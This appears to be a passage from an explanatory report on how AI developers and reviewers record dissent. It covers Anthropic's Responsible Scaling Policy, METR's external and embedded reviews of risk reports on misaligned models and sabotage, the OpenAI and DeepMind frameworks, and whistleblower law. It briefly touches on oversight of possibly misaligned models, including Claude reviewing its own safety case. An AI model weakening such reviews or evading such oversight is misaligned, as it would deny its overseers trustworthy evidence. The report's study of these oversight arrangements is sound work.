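Neither Cooke's model nor the surprisingly popular method appears to have been tried on AI capability, and no developer has published a threshold determination that used either. The surprisingly popular method would be easy to test, because LEAP has already asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would pick each scenario for 2030. It would only have to ask them a question about what AI can do today, and collect both their own answers and their predictions of the panel's answers.

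## Rules and institutions for recording dissent

A survey method can preserve a minority view only until someone has to make a decision. After that, it matters who receives the view, who can overrule it and whether the public hears about it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains detailed rules on these points.

### How an objection travels inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, and the company then asks other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic can go ahead with its plans for the models.

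Those who approve a report then send it to Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes the Trust as a body that advises on major decisions about AI risk and can appoint a majority of the board. Its members include former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

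An employee's objection should therefore reach people who took no part in the decision, but only after the decision. The policy doesn't require the two executives to answer the objection or Anthropic to publish it. The authors can also use comments to improve the draft, but if they fix a weak argument because a colleague criticized it, readers of the final report won't know that anyone disagreed.

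The two executives can approve a Risk Report without the board and the Trust unless Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and a major reason for going ahead anyway is that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Only then must the board and the Trust approve the report themselves.

A Risk Report must undergo outside review if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

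External review is required only when the company officially finds that a model is above the threshold. If three of the company's specialists think a model is above the threshold but the company finds that it is below, no external review is required, even if the specialists are right. Since April 2026, however, the Trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing reviewers. The specialists' best hope is that the Trust reads their comments and requests a review.

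Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the threshold should make outside review compulsory for some later reports. But the company based that announcement on its overall pace and on future models, so it isn't clear which current models count.

Even a required review can come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but it hasn't committed to that.

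In July Anthropic also stopped guaranteeing the unredacted report to all employees with regular clearance. Now at least 200 receive it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. These are sensible reasons, but Anthropic also relies on staff who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and there may now be fewer of them.

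### Reporting a breach and disagreeing with a judgement

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one of the available executives must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about that officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, even on reports it couldn't substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach involving a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional. Anthropic (2026) posted a revised reporting procedure in March that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

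An Anthropic engineer who thinks the company followed every rule and still misjudged a model has no breach to report, but can comment on the next Risk Report, if the company asks, or speak publicly. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Such agreements have been an obstacle elsewhere. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the demand.

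Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year. The check covers the company's procedures but not its conclusions, so an auditor could confirm that every comment reached the board without assessing whether the comments were right.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a panel of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. That person can decide without the group, so its members can't block a release by delaying. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

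If the chief executive overrules the group, the record should therefore show it. A split within the group might go unrecorded, because the framework has no rule for recording one or passing on the minority's reasons. The framework also contains no promise to tell the public when the chief executive rejects the group's advice.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, committees such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The framework has no procedure for committee members who disagree with the plan or for publishing their disagreement.

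Either company may handle dissent well in private. But if a company hasn't published a rule, outsiders can't tell when the company breaks it, and employees can't appeal to it.

### What METR has been able to see and publish

Anthropic first tried outside review of a full risk assessment in 2025, as practice for obligations it expected to have later. In a pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the danger from misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible. METR received an unredacted copy, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. It also received a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

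Access to that critique was valuable because an outside reviewer has only weeks to learn a company's systems, while an internal team already knows where the argument is weak. The reviewer can also compare the critique with the report to see which objections the authors answered. Anthropic published the internal team's review and METR's with the report, so the public could compare all three. The current policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish an internal review.

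Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misaligned models. Claude may well catch errors, but it can't count as an independent critic because the report is about whether Claude is safe.

METR's later reviews set out its disagreements one by one. Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers to cover the adequacy of the information, the quality of the reasoning, the redactions and any disagreements with key claims. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR could therefore agree that the risk was very low and still record that the evidence presented didn't establish this. If Anthropic had asked METR only to approve or reject the conclusion, METR would have appeared as a supporter, and its criticisms of the staff survey might have gone unrecorded.

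METR has also kept a public record of errors that Anthropic later corrected. METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revised version it received on 3 March. It also published reviews of both versions of the February Risk Report, and recommended that people read its review of the original. If METR had reviewed only the corrected text, the public would have learned much less about what had been wrong. METR had to write the second review before the corrected report was public, so it promised another update if the published changes affected its opinion.

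The terms for publishing these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. In response to Anthropic's feedback, they made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved part of their methodology.

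A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to publish may soften a criticism before the company sees the draft. Readers can't detect that. If companies blocked the harshest reviews, the published ones would also make outside experts look more satisfied than they were. There is no evidence that either happened here, and METR expects different terms in future.

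Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment of acceleration at the company, but METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

### When the public sees only part of the evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap and increase the risks that worried METR.

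This argument is serious because a recipe for faster AI research could be dangerous. However, it gives a company more reason to withhold evidence as the findings get more alarming, so readers would be least able to check the assessments that matter most.

The debate after METR's report shows the effect. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord put the speed-up at about 1.4× instead of 2×. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion and were just the part Anthropic hadn't redacted.

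Ord and METR could both be right, since his criticism may weaken the public evidence without weakening METR's conclusion. But METR can't answer him with the evidence it found most informative. That evidence might not settle the argument anyway, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Someone else with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, so a second group of reviewers working separately from METR would help.

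### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

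NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what was redacted.

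Evaluators had to negotiate for such terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also says some researchers worry that the leading companies could have too much influence over independent reviews.

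Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and it hasn't given up its power to block publication in all of them:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

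METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after that review. A cautious start is understandable because the information is dangerous, but SecureBio has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, which decides whether to promote it.

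Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Avoiding equity deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to criticise them.

It is too early to judge the arrangement by METR's November findings. McCandlish says the study behind them began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a US law on frontier AI. Such a law could make a large difference, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement if it dislikes the results.

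### "Some experts" and named dissents

Large groups of experts must also choose how to publish disagreement. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on about a hundred experts and has an advisory panel with members from some 30 countries. Its first full edition, in January 2025, mostly reported disagreements as a range of opinion. For example, it stated that experts variously expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. It also stated that some experts found it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so great.

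This format keeps minority views in the text and lets experts contribute without having to defend every sentence. But the report doesn't count the people who hold each view, so "some" could mean three or forty. It also doesn't name them, so nobody can later check who was right.

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgement of US intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can include its own view under its name. In October 2002 most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented because it found the evidence inadequate, and it refused to predict when Iraq might get a weapon.

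Part of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's specialists thought they were poorly suited to that use, and the State Department bureau accepted the specialists' judgement. The Department of Energy still agreed with the majority that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, but for other reasons.

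Because the estimate named the agencies, its readers could see that the doubts about the tubes came from the department with expertise in centrifuges, and that this department doubted one piece of evidence but did not reject the conclusion. Days later the government published an unclassified paper saying that "most" specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment and "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers of that version couldn't tell who the doubters were or what they knew. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the public paper for dropping the dissents and caveats.

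Recording the dissent did not stop Congress from authorising the use of force about a week after the public paper appeared. Members could have read the classified estimate, but the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond its summary. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. Because the dissent was in writing, people could later establish who had been right and on what grounds. But the State Department bureau had not dissented from the estimate's finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

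### Names, candour and consequences

Naming dissenters helps readers weigh their views, but it can also discourage people from dissenting. An employee who tells colleagues that a valuable model is too dangerous to release may worry about missing a promotion or stopping a friend's project. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure, although in a survey of 16 people, a few details about someone's job could identify them.

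One possible compromise is to name the agency but not the individual analyst, as the intelligence estimates do. Anthropic did something similar in its 2025 pilot when it published a critique under the name of an internal team. Readers could see that the critics worked on finding faults in safety arguments, and no single employee had to take responsibility for the criticism. This works only if the team is large enough to keep its members anonymous and they can agree.

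Individuals can sometimes be more definite than an organisation. METR concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, was more direct. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, she said that from her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. An Anthropic employee would have taken a greater risk by saying this under their own name.

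Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold five days after METR published its assessment. The timing makes it plausible that METR influenced the company, but McCandlish had already said that the company was preparing its own analysis. Anthropic and METR also disagreed less than their opposing findings suggest. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than 2× in August, and METR got 1.97× from the company's private numbers.

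Rodriguez also notes that Anthropic hadn't said what it would do about meeting the threshold, only that it was evaluating the implications. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to answer an external reviewer's disagreements or to change a decision because of them. A modest improvement would be to require a written answer to each significant objection, including what evidence would change the company's position. Executives could still reject the objection after answering it.

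### What the law protects

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects these staff if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation.

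Believing that a model has crossed a company's capability threshold doesn't automatically qualify. The thresholds are partly early warnings, so someone could be right that a model has crossed one and still have no evidence of a specific danger. The law gives more help if the company misrepresents its evidence. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An employee who learned that a company had knowingly hidden alarming test results could have a violation to report.

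The protection also leaves out many people with relevant knowledge. It doesn't cover most engineers who use a new model every day, because they aren't responsible for managing its risks. California's general whistleblower law does protect them if they report a suspected violation. METR's embedded staff aren't Anthropic employees, so they depend mainly on their contract. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't cover statements to journalists or the public either.

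The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers a wider range of people, including contractors and former workers as well as employees. It still requires a suspected breach, so an engineer who thinks the company misinterpreted a survey or a test score, but accepts that it followed the law, has no claim under the directive.
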